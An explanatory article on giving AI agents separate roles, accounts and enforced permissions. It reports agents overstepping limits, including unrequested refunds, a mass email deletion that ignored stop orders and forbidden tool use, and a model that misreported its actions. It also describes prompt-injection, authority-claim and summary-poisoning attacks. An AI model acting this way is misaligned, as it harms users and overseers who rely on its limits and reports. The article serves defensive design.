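# Giving several AI agents separate roles, email accounts and enforced permissions inside one organisation

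## What a role, an account and a limit mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions such as sending mail or changing records over many steps. A chatbot returns text to its user, while some of the text an agent produces is a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something such as look up an order, attach an invoice or send a reply. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions (2026) notes that agents chain such calls across several systems without any single person approving each step. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports Microsoft's own count of more than 50 million agents on Agent 365, its platform for organisations to manage agents.

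A company that runs more than one agent has to decide what each of them is for. Take Marlow & Pike, an invented wholesaler of catering supplies with 60 staff and four agents, each with its own address at the company's domain:

- The support agent, support@marlowpike.example, answers customers' questions about orders and returns.
- The billing agent, billing@marlowpike.example, sends invoices and chases late payments.
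- The recruiting agent, recruiting@marlowpike.example, reads job applications and arranges interviews.
- The operations agent, operations@marlowpike.example, watches stock levels and writes to suppliers.

Each of these jobs is a role, and the company bases the agent's permissions on it. A permission lets an agent perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as reading customer records. An agent's lane is the full set of actions, data and recipients that belong to its role. The recruiting agent's lane includes reading CVs and writing to applicants, but not access to customers' invoices.

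A role by itself places no technical limit on what an agent can do. If all four agents at Marlow & Pike shared one login with access to everything, the company's systems would treat them as a single user, despite their separate job descriptions.

### Who is acting, and what the account may do

A tool call must pass two checks before it takes effect. Authentication establishes which account is making the call, and authorisation establishes whether that account may do what the call requests. The same checks apply to staff. A password gets the warehouse manager into the accounts system, and her permissions there determine whether she can open the payroll.

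When software authenticates, an identity service usually issues it an access token, a temporary digital pass that the agent attaches to its requests. The mail server or database uses the token to identify the requester and the permissions granted. In Microsoft's products, the identity service is Entra, which handles accounts and sign-ins for both staff and agents.

Logging in does not determine what an agent is allowed to do. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act* (2026) describes an agent that may summarise a security alert. Whether it may also disable an account or shut down a service is a separate decision, even though it uses the same login.

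An agent identity is an account that belongs to the agent itself, with its own identifier, credentials and log entries. Microsoft's version also has a display name, which people see in Outlook and Teams, and it can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. The sponsor matters most when something goes wrong and somebody needs to find a person who knows what the agent was supposed to be doing.

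### Three ways to hold access

Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365 divides agents by where they get their permissions: from the person making the request, from an application's own grant, or from a user account that belongs to the agent.

Delegated access is an arrangement in which the agent acts with the permissions of the person who asked. Microsoft also describes this as acting on behalf of a user. If a sales clerk asks the support agent for a customer's order history, the agent can fetch only what the clerk could have opened herself. The clerk has to consent first, and the access lasts only as long as the request. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series for the security company Red Canary, gives the rule more exactly. What the agent can do is the overlap of two sets:

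effective permissions = (permissions granted to the agent) ∩ (permissions of the person)

Suppose the billing agent may read and send mail, and the finance director may read mail, send mail and approve payments. On her behalf the agent can read and send mail, but it can't approve a payment. The formula also means that an agent's role isn't entirely fixed. The agent's own permissions set the most it can do, and within that limit its access depends on who is asking. The same billing agent can do more for the finance director than for a warehouse picker.

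Delegated access also requires a signed-in person whose permissions the agent can use. An agent that checks stock at three in the morning has no such person, so it acts as an application, with permissions that an administrator has approved. An earlier edition of Microsoft's guide to Agent 365 gives the example of an agent that can read one SharePoint site (a shared document store) and send email from a particular mailbox. An administrator must approve such permissions because they can give an agent access to many people's data at once, and no single employee can consent for all of them.

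The remaining arrangement, the closest to hiring a colleague, gives the agent its own user identity. The agent has an entry in the company directory, can join groups and Teams channels, and can have a mailbox. Microsoft's account documentation describes this user identity as an optional second account, permanently tied to one agent identity. The account has no password, and an administrator can't assign it a privileged administrative role.

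An agent with its own user identity gains access as people share things with it. Copying it into an email gives it the whole thread, including attachments, and it can open a shared file until someone revokes its access. Microsoft's table of access types describes this as "persistent, accumulative access" and delegated access as "ephemeral". Such agents were still in a preview programme in May 2026, so the details may change.

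A customer who receives an email from billing@marlowpike.example cannot tell from the address whether it came from an application with permission to send from the billing mailbox or an agent with a full user account. Inside the company, the two arrangements differ in what the agent can read, how long it has that access, and what the log records.

### Whose name appears in the log

Microsoft's access tokens can identify both a subject, the account in whose name a request runs, and an actor, the software making the request. According to Microsoft's description of the tokens, the agent is always the actor, and only the subject changes.

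| How the agent holds access | Whose permissions count | Subject of the token | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | The overlap of the person's and the agent's | The person | The agent |
| As an application | The agent's, as an administrator approved them | The agent | The agent |
| Under its own user identity | Those of the agent's user account | The agent's user account | The agent |

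When an agent acts for a user, Auth0, another identity provider, also keeps the user as the subject and records the agent in a separate actor field.

So the information exists at the moment of the request, but it may not all reach the log that an investigator opens first. Graeber's tests from May 2026 are more useful than the specifications for seeing how much does, because he printed the raw entries.

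Graeber had an agent with delegated access email an outside address with the subject line "Here is your invoice". The mail log lists Graeber's address as both the user and the mailbox owner, with the agent's identifier in a separate field. Anyone who reads only the user field will conclude that Graeber sent the message. The log entry also lists the option to save a copy in Sent Items as off, so he might not have found the message in his own mailbox.

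When the agent acted as an application, Graeber found its name, Agent001, in the audit log and an empty user field in the matching request record. Neither record names a human because no human was signed in, so an investigator has to look up the agent's owner or sponsor to learn who was responsible.

The agent with its own user account left the most misleading trace. It posted a link in a Teams channel. The log entry, which Graeber reproduces, shows an ordinary-looking address, MrRoboto4 at the company's domain, and the same user-type code as the human who later reported the message. Teams labelled the sender as an agent on screen, but in the logs only the linked sign-in record identified it as one.

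In its article on logging, Microsoft tells administrators to check the agentType field, where any value other than "notAgentic" indicates that an agent was involved. But in a separate FAQ, it warns that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. Graeber's application test supports the warning, because the audit entry for an action that an agent certainly performed was marked "notAgentic". He suspected the cause was unfinished work in a preview product, and Microsoft may have fixed it since. An organisation should still test this on its own system before taking "notAgentic" in an audit log as proof that no agent was involved. The sign-in log marked the agent correctly in all three of Graeber's tests.

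All of this assumes the agent has its own identity to record. If an employee gives the agent their password, the log may show only the employee, which is one reason NIST, the US standards institute, opposes shared credentials.

### An instruction in the prompt and a limit in the software

Marlow & Pike does not want its support agent to issue refunds. It can try to prevent this in two ways, which usually look identical.

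An organisation can write "never issue refunds" in a support agent's prompt, the text given to the model before it starts work. This is a prompt instruction, a limit that holds only if the model follows it. Suppose an angry, persuasive customer writes in and the model produces a refund call anyway. The call goes to the payment system under the support agent's account. If that account has refund permission, the payment system pays out, because it doesn't receive the prompt and can't enforce the instruction.

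The company can instead leave refund permission off the agent's account. The model may still produce the same call, but the payment system finds no such permission on the account and returns an error. This is an enforced limit because software outside the model refuses the action, no matter how capable the model is or how persuasive the customer is.

According to Microsoft's guidance on permissions, a common mistake is to rely on prompts, or on the assurance that "the agent will only do X", instead of a hard authorisation boundary. How often prompt instructions fail has to be measured, but they differ from an enforced limit whatever the failure rate. Even if a model obeyed the refund rule 999 times in 1,000, the company would have no refund limit in the remaining case.

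Enforced limits cover an agent's actions but not its statements. An agent without refund permission can still write "your refund is on its way" to a customer, even though it cannot issue one. Permission systems also cannot express tone, wording or judgement, so prompt instructions remain the ordinary tool for those.

The other weakness is that an enforced limit blocks only actions the account has no permission for. According to Microsoft's authorisation reference, Microsoft blocks certain high-risk permissions for agents, so an administrator can't grant them even by mistake. Graeber gives the example of permission to read and change every user's profile. In his application test, however, Agent001 added a new secret (a password for software) to the template behind a different group of agents, which Graeber calls a route to wider privileges and lasting access. The platform's check worked as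 designed when it allowed this, because someone had made the mistake of giving Agent001 permission to do it.

### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

Prompt injection is text in a message, file or web page that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a CV sent to the recruiting agent might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to forward every other application to an outside address. The model receives both the CV and the company's instructions as text, and nothing in that text reliably shows which instructions it should follow.

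A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. For example, a warehouse picker with no access to customer accounts might ask the billing agent what a hotel owes, and get an answer because the agent can see the account. Microsoft's Agent 365 documentation warns that, without guardrails, anyone who can talk to an agent with its own user identity may receive answers based on everything the agent can read.

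Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the permissions its work needs. It limits what an agent can do after reading a hostile CV, though it doesn't keep the CV away from the model. Microsoft's guidance describes how teams usually end up breaking the rule. They give an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the job expands from finding problems to fixing them, they add wider permissions than the new task requires instead of redesigning the role.

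## What goes wrong when a limit exists only in the prompt

When an agent's account has wider permissions than its work needs, only the prompt restricts the agent to that work. Suppose Marlow & Pike connects its support agent to the payment system through the billing agent's account, because that takes ten minutes and setting up a new account takes an afternoon. The support agent can now issue refunds, and the only safeguard is a sentence in its prompt telling it not to.

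### How a written limit gives way

A model receives its prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the conversation as one long text, and it produces its next output from all of it. That text includes the refund rule, a customer's message asking for her money back, and the description of a refund tool that does exactly what she asks. Developers train models to complete the task in front of them, and completing this one requires the tool that the rule forbids.

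This can happen without an attack. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes a case from his own testing. The agent's job was to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and called the part of the system that changes permissions, which no one had asked it to do. The case shows that slight pressure can move an agent outside its job, but not that the agent broke a rule, because Vuppala mentions no written ban. He also doesn't name the model.

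A claim of authority adds to the pressure. Managers do grant exceptions to company rules, so a message that begins "I'm the finance director" looks like a legitimate reason to set the refund rule aside. The model can't verify the claim from the words alone.

An attacker can also use prompt injection to contradict the rule. A document attached to a customer's email might state that the company lifted its refund rule on Monday, and the model may mistake this for a real update.

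The rule can also disappear from the text the model works from. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for hours fills it. The software that runs the agent then has a model summarise the older material and replaces that material with the summary, which developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out the refund rule, the agent carries on without it.

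### An experiment with 507 tools

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models choose tools outside their role. The study used 507 tools modelled on real services, such as Stripe for payments and Slack for messages, each labelled with its field of work. It also used 200 tasks written by hand. Each task assigns the agent to one field and asks for something that a tool from another field does best. In one task, an agent that keeps customer records has to update a client's entry and also charge the client's card for a renewal, which is outside its role.

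The tasks fall into four groups of 50. In one group the request names the forbidden operation, and in another the operation is only implied. In a third the request includes a claim of special authority, and in the last a harmless step comes before the forbidden one.

For each task the model saw between 71 and 182 tools and had to pick one. Uppala ran every task under three conditions:

- **No guidance.** The model saw the tools from both fields, with no rule about which to use.
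- **Allowlist in the prompt.** The model saw the same tools, and the prompt named each permitted tool, forbade all others however the request was worded, and described a breach as a security violation.
- **Forbidden tools removed.** A tool gateway, a service between agents and their tools, took the forbidden tools off the list before the model saw it.

The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

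| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The allowlist reduced forbidden choices for every model overall, but by very different amounts. Llama's fell from 132 to 8, while Qwen's fell from 97 to 74. When the request only implied the forbidden step, the allowlist had no visible benefit for Qwen, which chose a forbidden tool in 26 of 50 tasks without guidance and in 29 with the allowlist. An organisation couldn't have predicted this ranking from how the models behaved without guidance, because Qwen had the lowest rate of forbidden choices then.

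Claims of authority had the most effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. It chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks with no guidance and in 22% with the allowlist. In Uppala's example, someone writes "I'm the CFO" to an analytics agent, which reports on data, then tells it to override the access controls and asks for an urgent refund of $5,000. Haiku chose Stripe's refund tool. At Marlow & Pike, anyone who knows the address support@marlowpike.example could send the same message.

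Uppala attributes such results to training that rewards models for completing tasks and following authority figures. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare versions of one model that differ only in their training.

The paper's abstract misleadingly gives 48 to 68% as the range for models explicitly told not to use the tools. In the results section, those figures are for models given no guidance, which broke no rule by picking the tool that fit. The figures for broken instructions are 4.0, 11.5 and 37.0%.

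### How far those figures carry

Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. When only a forbidden tool could satisfy a request, a model could obey the rule only by calling a permitted tool that didn't fit the job. A sensible agent would decline or ask a question, and most working agents can do so, so the results probably overstate how often they would break the rule.

Uppala's follow-up let the models choose whether to call a tool. It included 100 requests that the agent could not properly fulfil with its permitted tools. With the allowlist alone, Haiku called no tool in 99% of them. On its own, that result suggests that the 11.5% resulted mostly from the forced choice.

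But the follow-up also included 140 ordinary requests that the agent was allowed to fulfil, and with the same kind of prompt Haiku got only 19.3% of those right. Its success rate was about as low with no guidance, so the allowlist didn't cause the problem. Some of Haiku's restraint on the other 100 requests may therefore have been a general reluctance to call tools. Llama and Qwen were less restrained. With the allowlist alone, they called no tool in 13% and 35%, respectively, of the requests they couldn't fulfil. Uppala doesn't report how many of their remaining calls went to forbidden tools and how many to permitted ones that didn't fit.

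The choice of models also limits the result. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small models from 2024, and a company choosing a model for its customer mail in late 2026 would probably pick a stronger one. Uppala also used only one prompt template, and acknowledges that worked examples or step-by-step reasoning might lower the rates.

The 0% follows from the system's design. Forbidden tools aren't on the list the model chooses from, and the gateway refuses any call that names one anyway. The result would therefore have been the same with 20 tasks or 20,000, and with any model, so it doesn't measure how well the models behave.

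So the experiment is good evidence that an explicit allowlist can fail and that its failure rate varies widely between models, but it's weak evidence about the rate for any particular model a company might use today.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

A failure rate of 4% sounds tolerable until an agent has handled a week of mail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of producing a breach, and the attempts are independent of one another, then over *n* attempts:

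chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Llama's 4%, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.96^20, or about 44%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 56%. At Haiku's 11.5% it is about 91%, and at Qwen's 37% a breach is practically certain. The 4% is uncertain because 8 breaches in 200 tasks are consistent with a true rate between 1.8% and 7.7%, which gives a chance of roughly 30 to 80% of at least one breach in 20 attempts.

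An attempt in this sense can be an ordinary request. For Marlow & Pike's support agent, it is any message best handled with the refund tool, and customers of a catering wholesaler regularly ask for refunds. Plain requests weren't much easier for the models to handle, either. With the allowlist in place, Haiku chose a forbidden tool in 12% of the tasks that simply named the forbidden operation, about the same as its overall rate.

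The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, and could make the estimate too high or too low. Uppala ran the models at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness, so the same text should produce the same choice each time. Llama's 4%, or eight of the 200 tasks, is therefore closer to the share of messages that cause a breach than to the chance of a breach each time a message is sent. Sending one of those eight 20 times would probably produce 20 breaches, while repeating one of the other 192 would probably produce none.

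Failures also cluster by type of request. With the allowlist, Haiku made 11 forbidden choices in the 50 tasks that claimed authority, but none in the 50 that put a harmless step first. If 20 messages all come from one group, as they might if one person sent them, the formula and the observed rates give a 99% chance of a breach for claims of authority and zero for requests that put a harmless step first. Averaged over all four groups, the chance is about 71% instead of 91%.

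A determined attacker pushes the figure up, because they can reword a refused request and try again, and later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Also, if compaction removes the rule, the model handles every later request in that session without it. The 56% and 91% figures show how quickly a small rate adds up, but they aren't forecasts for a particular company's mailbox.

### Newer models, with the rule in view

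*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that limits set in the prompt worked much better. Each scenario gave the agent a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company or not to buy anything above $100, then a stretch of routine work, and then a request it could satisfy only by breaking the rule.

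None of the seven models broke the rule in 189 runs while it was still in the text. Five of the models were also tested in a larger set of 270 further runs, and none broke it there either. With no rule, the seven models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so the rule clearly affected their behaviour.

Chen's and Uppala's results are compatible because the tests differed. Chen's models were newer, and each had one short rule to follow instead of a long list of permitted tools. Chen's requests in this condition also came without an attack. Chen's figure is probably the better guide for a company whose agent has a short, clear rule in view and isn't being pressed to break it. Chen found no breaches, but the margin of error for the larger test runs up to 1.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in 20 independent attempts is about 25%.

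A company also can't count on the next model to follow such limits better than the last. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. One of the problems was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also less truthful than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, which is a problem for any company that relies on an agent's own account of its work.

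In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explains why this is hard to fix. Developers have to balance "staying within scope" against what Jain calls laziness, when a model gives up as soon as a task meets friction. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Haiku's results in Uppala's follow-up look like the other end of this trade-off, since it made almost no calls where it should have made none but rarely succeeded where it should have acted.

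OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence on prompts than it may seem. Neither report contains failure rates or a claim that the model broke a specific written ban. Going ahead without permission is a different failure from ignoring the words "never issue refunds". However, OpenAI's tests did find that a more capable model was worse than the one before it at staying within its authorised scope.

### When the rule drops out of the text

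In February 2026, an agent ignored a written limit set by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was using OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of her messages ordering it to stop. The messages had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

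Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but Fortune (2026) reports that it lost her original instruction when she moved it to her real one. Yue thinks the larger volume of mail triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. The mailbox was her own, not a company system, but the same thing could happen to an agent in a shared support mailbox, where the deleted messages would include customers' orders.

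Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested her explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) by recreating the situation. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. Once the text passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process, unrelated to access tokens), the software compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything.

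The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary produced by compaction kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction, compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it. Losing the instruction made deletion more likely, but most of the sessions that lost it still passed without harm, so a company could run such an agent for weeks before noticing that the rule was gone.

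Wang and colleagues also repeated the instruction in the user's first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, but the agent still broke the rule in about one session in eight, perhaps because the summary it was working from described the job as deleting mail.

Chen ran a similar comparison on the seven models. After compaction, the rate of broken rules rose from zero to 30% overall. GLM-5.1 broke no rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 19% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 in 59%. For five models, Chen had a judge check whether the summaries kept the rules. Agents broke 38% of the rules that the summaries left out and none of those they kept. Chen set the software to summarise tightly, so summaries made with ordinary settings may leave out fewer rules.

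Breaches of rules specific to one organisation rose most after compaction, by 50 points. They rose by 6 points for rules against actions such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number, which developers train many models to refuse whether or not the prompt forbids them. Among the organisation-specific rules, models broke the email rule in 62% of runs and the spending limit in 43%. Marlow & Pike's ban on refunds is also organisation-specific, since a model would have no reason to refuse a refund unless the prompt forbade it.

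The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a company that picks a careful model for its agent may lose the benefit if it uses a cheaper one for the summaries.

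An attacker can also target the summary. Chen planted an instruction for the summarising model to leave out the rule in the material the agent was reading. GLM-5.1, which had kept to its rules after ordinary compaction, then broke them in 22% of runs. This attack can work without the agent obeying a hostile command, because the summary no longer contains the rule.

Fewer instructions were lost in long coding jobs with larger models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' instructions. Wang and colleagues found only 17% on average, but they had mostly inserted single sentences at the start of very long conversations, many of which they had made by joining unrelated ones. Salle and colleagues' figure better reflects ordinary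 use.

In those real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that models leave bans out of summaries because the task can continue without them. In their own experiments, the summaries lost constraints even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for them to be kept.

In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original. Some began cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still fully visible to them, which suggests that compaction isn't the only cause of rule-breaking.

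Where the company puts a rule makes a large difference. Most software for running agents can keep the system message, a block of instructions, intact while it summarises the rest. Chen put the same rules in different places and found no increase in breaches after compaction when they were in the system message, but a 50-point rise when they came as a user's standing instruction. So Marlow & Pike should put the refund rule in the system message. If a manager writes to the support agent on Tuesday, "no replies to the Harbour Hotel until I've seen them", that rule is in the text that compaction rewrites.

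### What to leave to the prompt

Tone is the clearest case for using a prompt instruction. Marlow & Pike's billing agent may send payment reminders, and its account permits both friendly and stern ones. Software can check that the recipient is a customer with an unpaid invoice, but it can't easily check that a café three days late for the first time gets a friendly note and a hotel two months behind gets a stern one. The company can put this instruction in the prompt and apologise if the model occasionally gets it wrong.

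Priorities work the same way. The support agent is allowed to answer any customer's message, so the company can use the prompt to put a missing delivery for tonight's wedding ahead of a question about next year's catalogue. The operations agent is allowed to write to either of two approved suppliers, and its prompt can include a rule to prefer the cheaper one unless stock will run out before that supplier can deliver. In both cases, the model chooses only among actions the company already permits.

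Where a rule belongs depends on how much harm a single breach would do. If the result would be an awkward email, the rule belongs in the prompt. If it would be a payment to a stranger or an applicant's CV in someone else's inbox, the company needs an enforced limit, however well the model did in testing.

Some rules belong in both the prompt and the permissions. When Uppala removed the forbidden tools in the follow-up, Llama still called another tool in 71% of the requests it couldn't properly fulfil. A support agent with no refund tool might likewise send a free replacement that nobody asked for. The prompt should therefore tell the agent that it can't issue refunds and should pass such requests to a named person in accounts.

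The prompt also has to stay short enough to be useful. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request, a quarter of the amount of text that triggered compaction in Wang and colleagues' inbox test. The models also didn't reliably follow the allowlist.

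## Dividing the work into roles and listing each role's permissions

Before Marlow & Pike can enforce a limit on any of its agents, someone has to write down what each agent needs. Working this out from the agent's tasks takes longer than picking one of the software's options, such as "read only" or "full access" in a mail connector, but it usually produces a shorter list of permissions.

### From tasks to permissions

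The procedure has four steps:

1. **List the tasks.** Each should be something a manager could ask a member of staff to do, such as "tell a customer where her order is". "Handle support" is too vague.
2. **List the actions and data each task needs.** To tell a customer where her order is, the agent has to read her message, look up the delivery and reply to her.
3. **Group the tasks into roles.** Tasks that use the same data and involve writing to the same people usually belong together.
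4. **Remove every permission that no task uses.**

Organisations have long divided their staff's work into roles and listed each role's permissions. NIST calls this role engineering in *Role Engineering and RBAC Standards* and recommends breaking each task into its parts.

Suppose Marlow & Pike's first draft lists 24 permissions. Four can be removed because no agent's task requires them, which leaves 20. The first is deleting mail, which the mail software bundles with reading and sending. The billing agent can change a customer's email address, although customers ring the office for that. The support agent can issue refunds, although its task is only to pass refund requests to accounts. The operations agent can approve the purchase orders it drafts, although approval is the finance director's job.

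Removing a permission achieves little if another one leads to the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) checked which of 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords, coding agents could reach under different settings. One agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing. In that mode it could still run commands, which can also edit files, so it could reach the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode. Marlow & Pike should therefore check whether its support agent, which can no longer issue refunds, can still give money away through store credit or free replacements.

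### The example company's twenty permissions

Under role-based access control, a company attaches permissions to a role and assigns accounts to that role. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, this replaces separate lists of permissions for each user, which are costly to maintain and prone to error. If Marlow & Pike adds a second support agent for the Christmas rush, it can assign the new account to the support role without choosing the permissions again.

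| No. | Role | Permission | Task that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support | Read the support mailbox | Answer customers' questions |
| 2 | Support | Reply to customers | Answer customers' questions |
| 3 | Support | Read orders and deliveries | Tell a customer where an order is |
| 4 | Support | Open a return | Take back faulty goods |
| 5 | Support | Add a note to a customer's record | Record a complaint |
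| 6 | Support | File a refund request with accounts | Pass on requests for refunds |
| 7 | Billing | Read the billing mailbox | Deal with replies to reminders |
| 8 | Billing | Read invoices and payments | Find late payers |
| 9 | Billing | Create an invoice | Bill a delivered order |
| 10 | Billing | Send invoices and reminders | Bill customers and chase late payments |
| 11 | Billing | Mark an invoice as disputed | Pause reminders during a dispute |
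| 12 | Recruiting | Read the recruiting mailbox | Receive applications |
| 13 | Recruiting | Read applications and CVs | Compare applicants with the vacancy |
| 14 | Recruiting | Write to applicants | Invite people to interview |
| 15 | Recruiting | See when managers are free | Arrange interviews |
| 16 | Recruiting | Book an interview | Arrange interviews |
| 17 | Operations | Read the operations mailbox | Read suppliers' replies |
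| 18 | Operations | Read stock levels | Spot items that are running low |
| 19 | Operations | Write to suppliers | Ask about prices and delivery |
| 20 | Operations | Draft a purchase order | Reorder stock |

If all four agents share one account, a hostile message that misleads any of them exposes all twenty permissions. When each agent has its own role and account, the message exposes six permissions if it misleads the support agent, five if it misleads the billing or recruiting agent, and four if it misleads the operations agent. An attacker who misleads two agents exposes at most eleven.

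These counts are useful for comparing ways to divide the same twenty permissions, but they don't show which role is the most dangerous, because some permissions are more dangerous than others. An attacker who can read stock levels learns how many whisks the company owns, while one who can read the applications gets people's addresses and employment histories.

### Limits that depend on the case

A role either includes a permission or doesn't. That is enough for reading stock levels, where whether the agent is allowed to do it never depends on the case, but not for drafting a purchase order, because an order for £200 of tea towels and one for £20,000 of ovens use the same permission.

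Attribute-based access control adds conditions to permissions. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method in which software checks facts about the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances, such as the time of day, against a written policy. Marlow & Pike could let the operations agent draft orders only up to £2,000, the billing agent send reminders only to the address on the customer's account, and the recruiting agent book interviews only in office hours.

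A company could express such conditions as extra roles, like "operations, small orders, weekdays", but the number of roles would soon become unmanageable. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) gives an example with ten yes-or-no facts, which could require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles, one for each combination. If four of the facts rarely change, such as a person's position, and six change often, such as the time, then using roles for the first four and rules for the other six requires at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules.

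With rules alone, an administrator may have to work through a large set of rules, in the order the system applies them, to find out what one account can do. Kuhn and colleagues therefore favour combining roles with rules that can only reduce what a role allows. An account then has only the permissions that both its role and the rules allow, the same kind of overlap as in delegated access.

This suits a small company well because the table of twenty still reliably shows the most each agent can do, and a badly written condition can't give the recruiting agent access to invoices.

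*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that shows why a role needs a limit on refund amounts. Six models were each asked ten times for an immediate refund of $1,200. The correct response was to pay nothing and escalate the request. A single agent with every tool paid a refund in 54 of the 60 runs. A specialist support agent responded correctly in 54 runs, but in the other six it paid out $500 that nobody had asked for. Nothing outside the model would have stopped it from paying the full $1,200.

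The researchers then tested a system with a software limit of $500 per refund, and no larger refund went out. Only one of the 60 runs included an attempt to exceed the limit, so confidence in the limit rests more on the design of the check than on this test. In nine other runs, the agent made an unrequested refund of exactly $500, which the limit allowed. An amount limit therefore caps the damage from a bad decision but doesn't prevent the decision. A per-payment limit also allows several payments in a row, so a company should set a daily total as well.

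Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder, which makes the system with the limit, and they tested a simulation of that system's permission checks. Their comparison between agents that all lacked the limit is more useful, because Skilder had less to gain from the result.

### Permissions to keep apart

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than separately. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive job so that no single account can complete it. Spending money is the usual example. At Marlow & Pike, the operations agent drafts a purchase order and the finance director approves it. If the agent could do both, a fake supplier might be able to steal money from the company with one convincing email. Role-based systems can enforce the split by making two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can assign both to the same account.

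Adding another agent doesn't necessarily divide authority. In an example from *AuthorityLens*, a bank's case handler can request compensation for a client but can't pay it until a payment reviewer approves. If the bank instead let the case handler pay directly and added a second handler with the same power, it would have two accounts that could be misled into paying instead of one. *AuthorityLens* calls this replication of authority. A company can test for it by asking whether either agent could finish the job if the other were switched off.

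A count of everything a system can do may not show how much an agent can do without approval. When researchers switched the coding agent Codex from asking for approval to full access, the number of outcomes it could reach rose only from 597 to 599. But 279 of those outcomes had needed a second party's approval, and the agent could now reach them alone.

The company should also avoid letting any one agent read mail from strangers, hold secrets and send messages anywhere. A stranger could email such an agent an instruction to send the secrets out. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this attack. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents as security-critical when they process untrusted outside content while able to use tools with serious consequences. It also considers how permissions held by several agents can combine, so the company should check its agents together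 as well as individually.

The support agent at Marlow & Pike has all three: it reads strangers' mail, can look up orders and can write to customers. It couldn't do its job without them, but the company can limit how it uses them. While handling a message, the agent may open only the orders of the customer who sent it, and may reply only to the address on that customer's account. Then, even if someone tricks the agent, it can disclose little that the recipient doesn't already know.

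The recruiting agent is harder to restrict. If it may email only applicants, an applicant could still put instructions in a CV that get the agent to send that applicant the other applications, because the address is permitted. The agent's permissions must therefore also prevent it from opening any other application while it handles one.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a stronger division, in which one model reads the untrusted text and another holds the permissions. The reading model returns only data in a strict format. For a CV, that might be a name, a vacancy number and a list of free dates. The second model, which books interviews, never sees the CV. The strict format matters because a free-text summary could pass along an instruction from the CV, which a date field has no room for. The drawback is that the second model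 can't judge anything the fields leave out.

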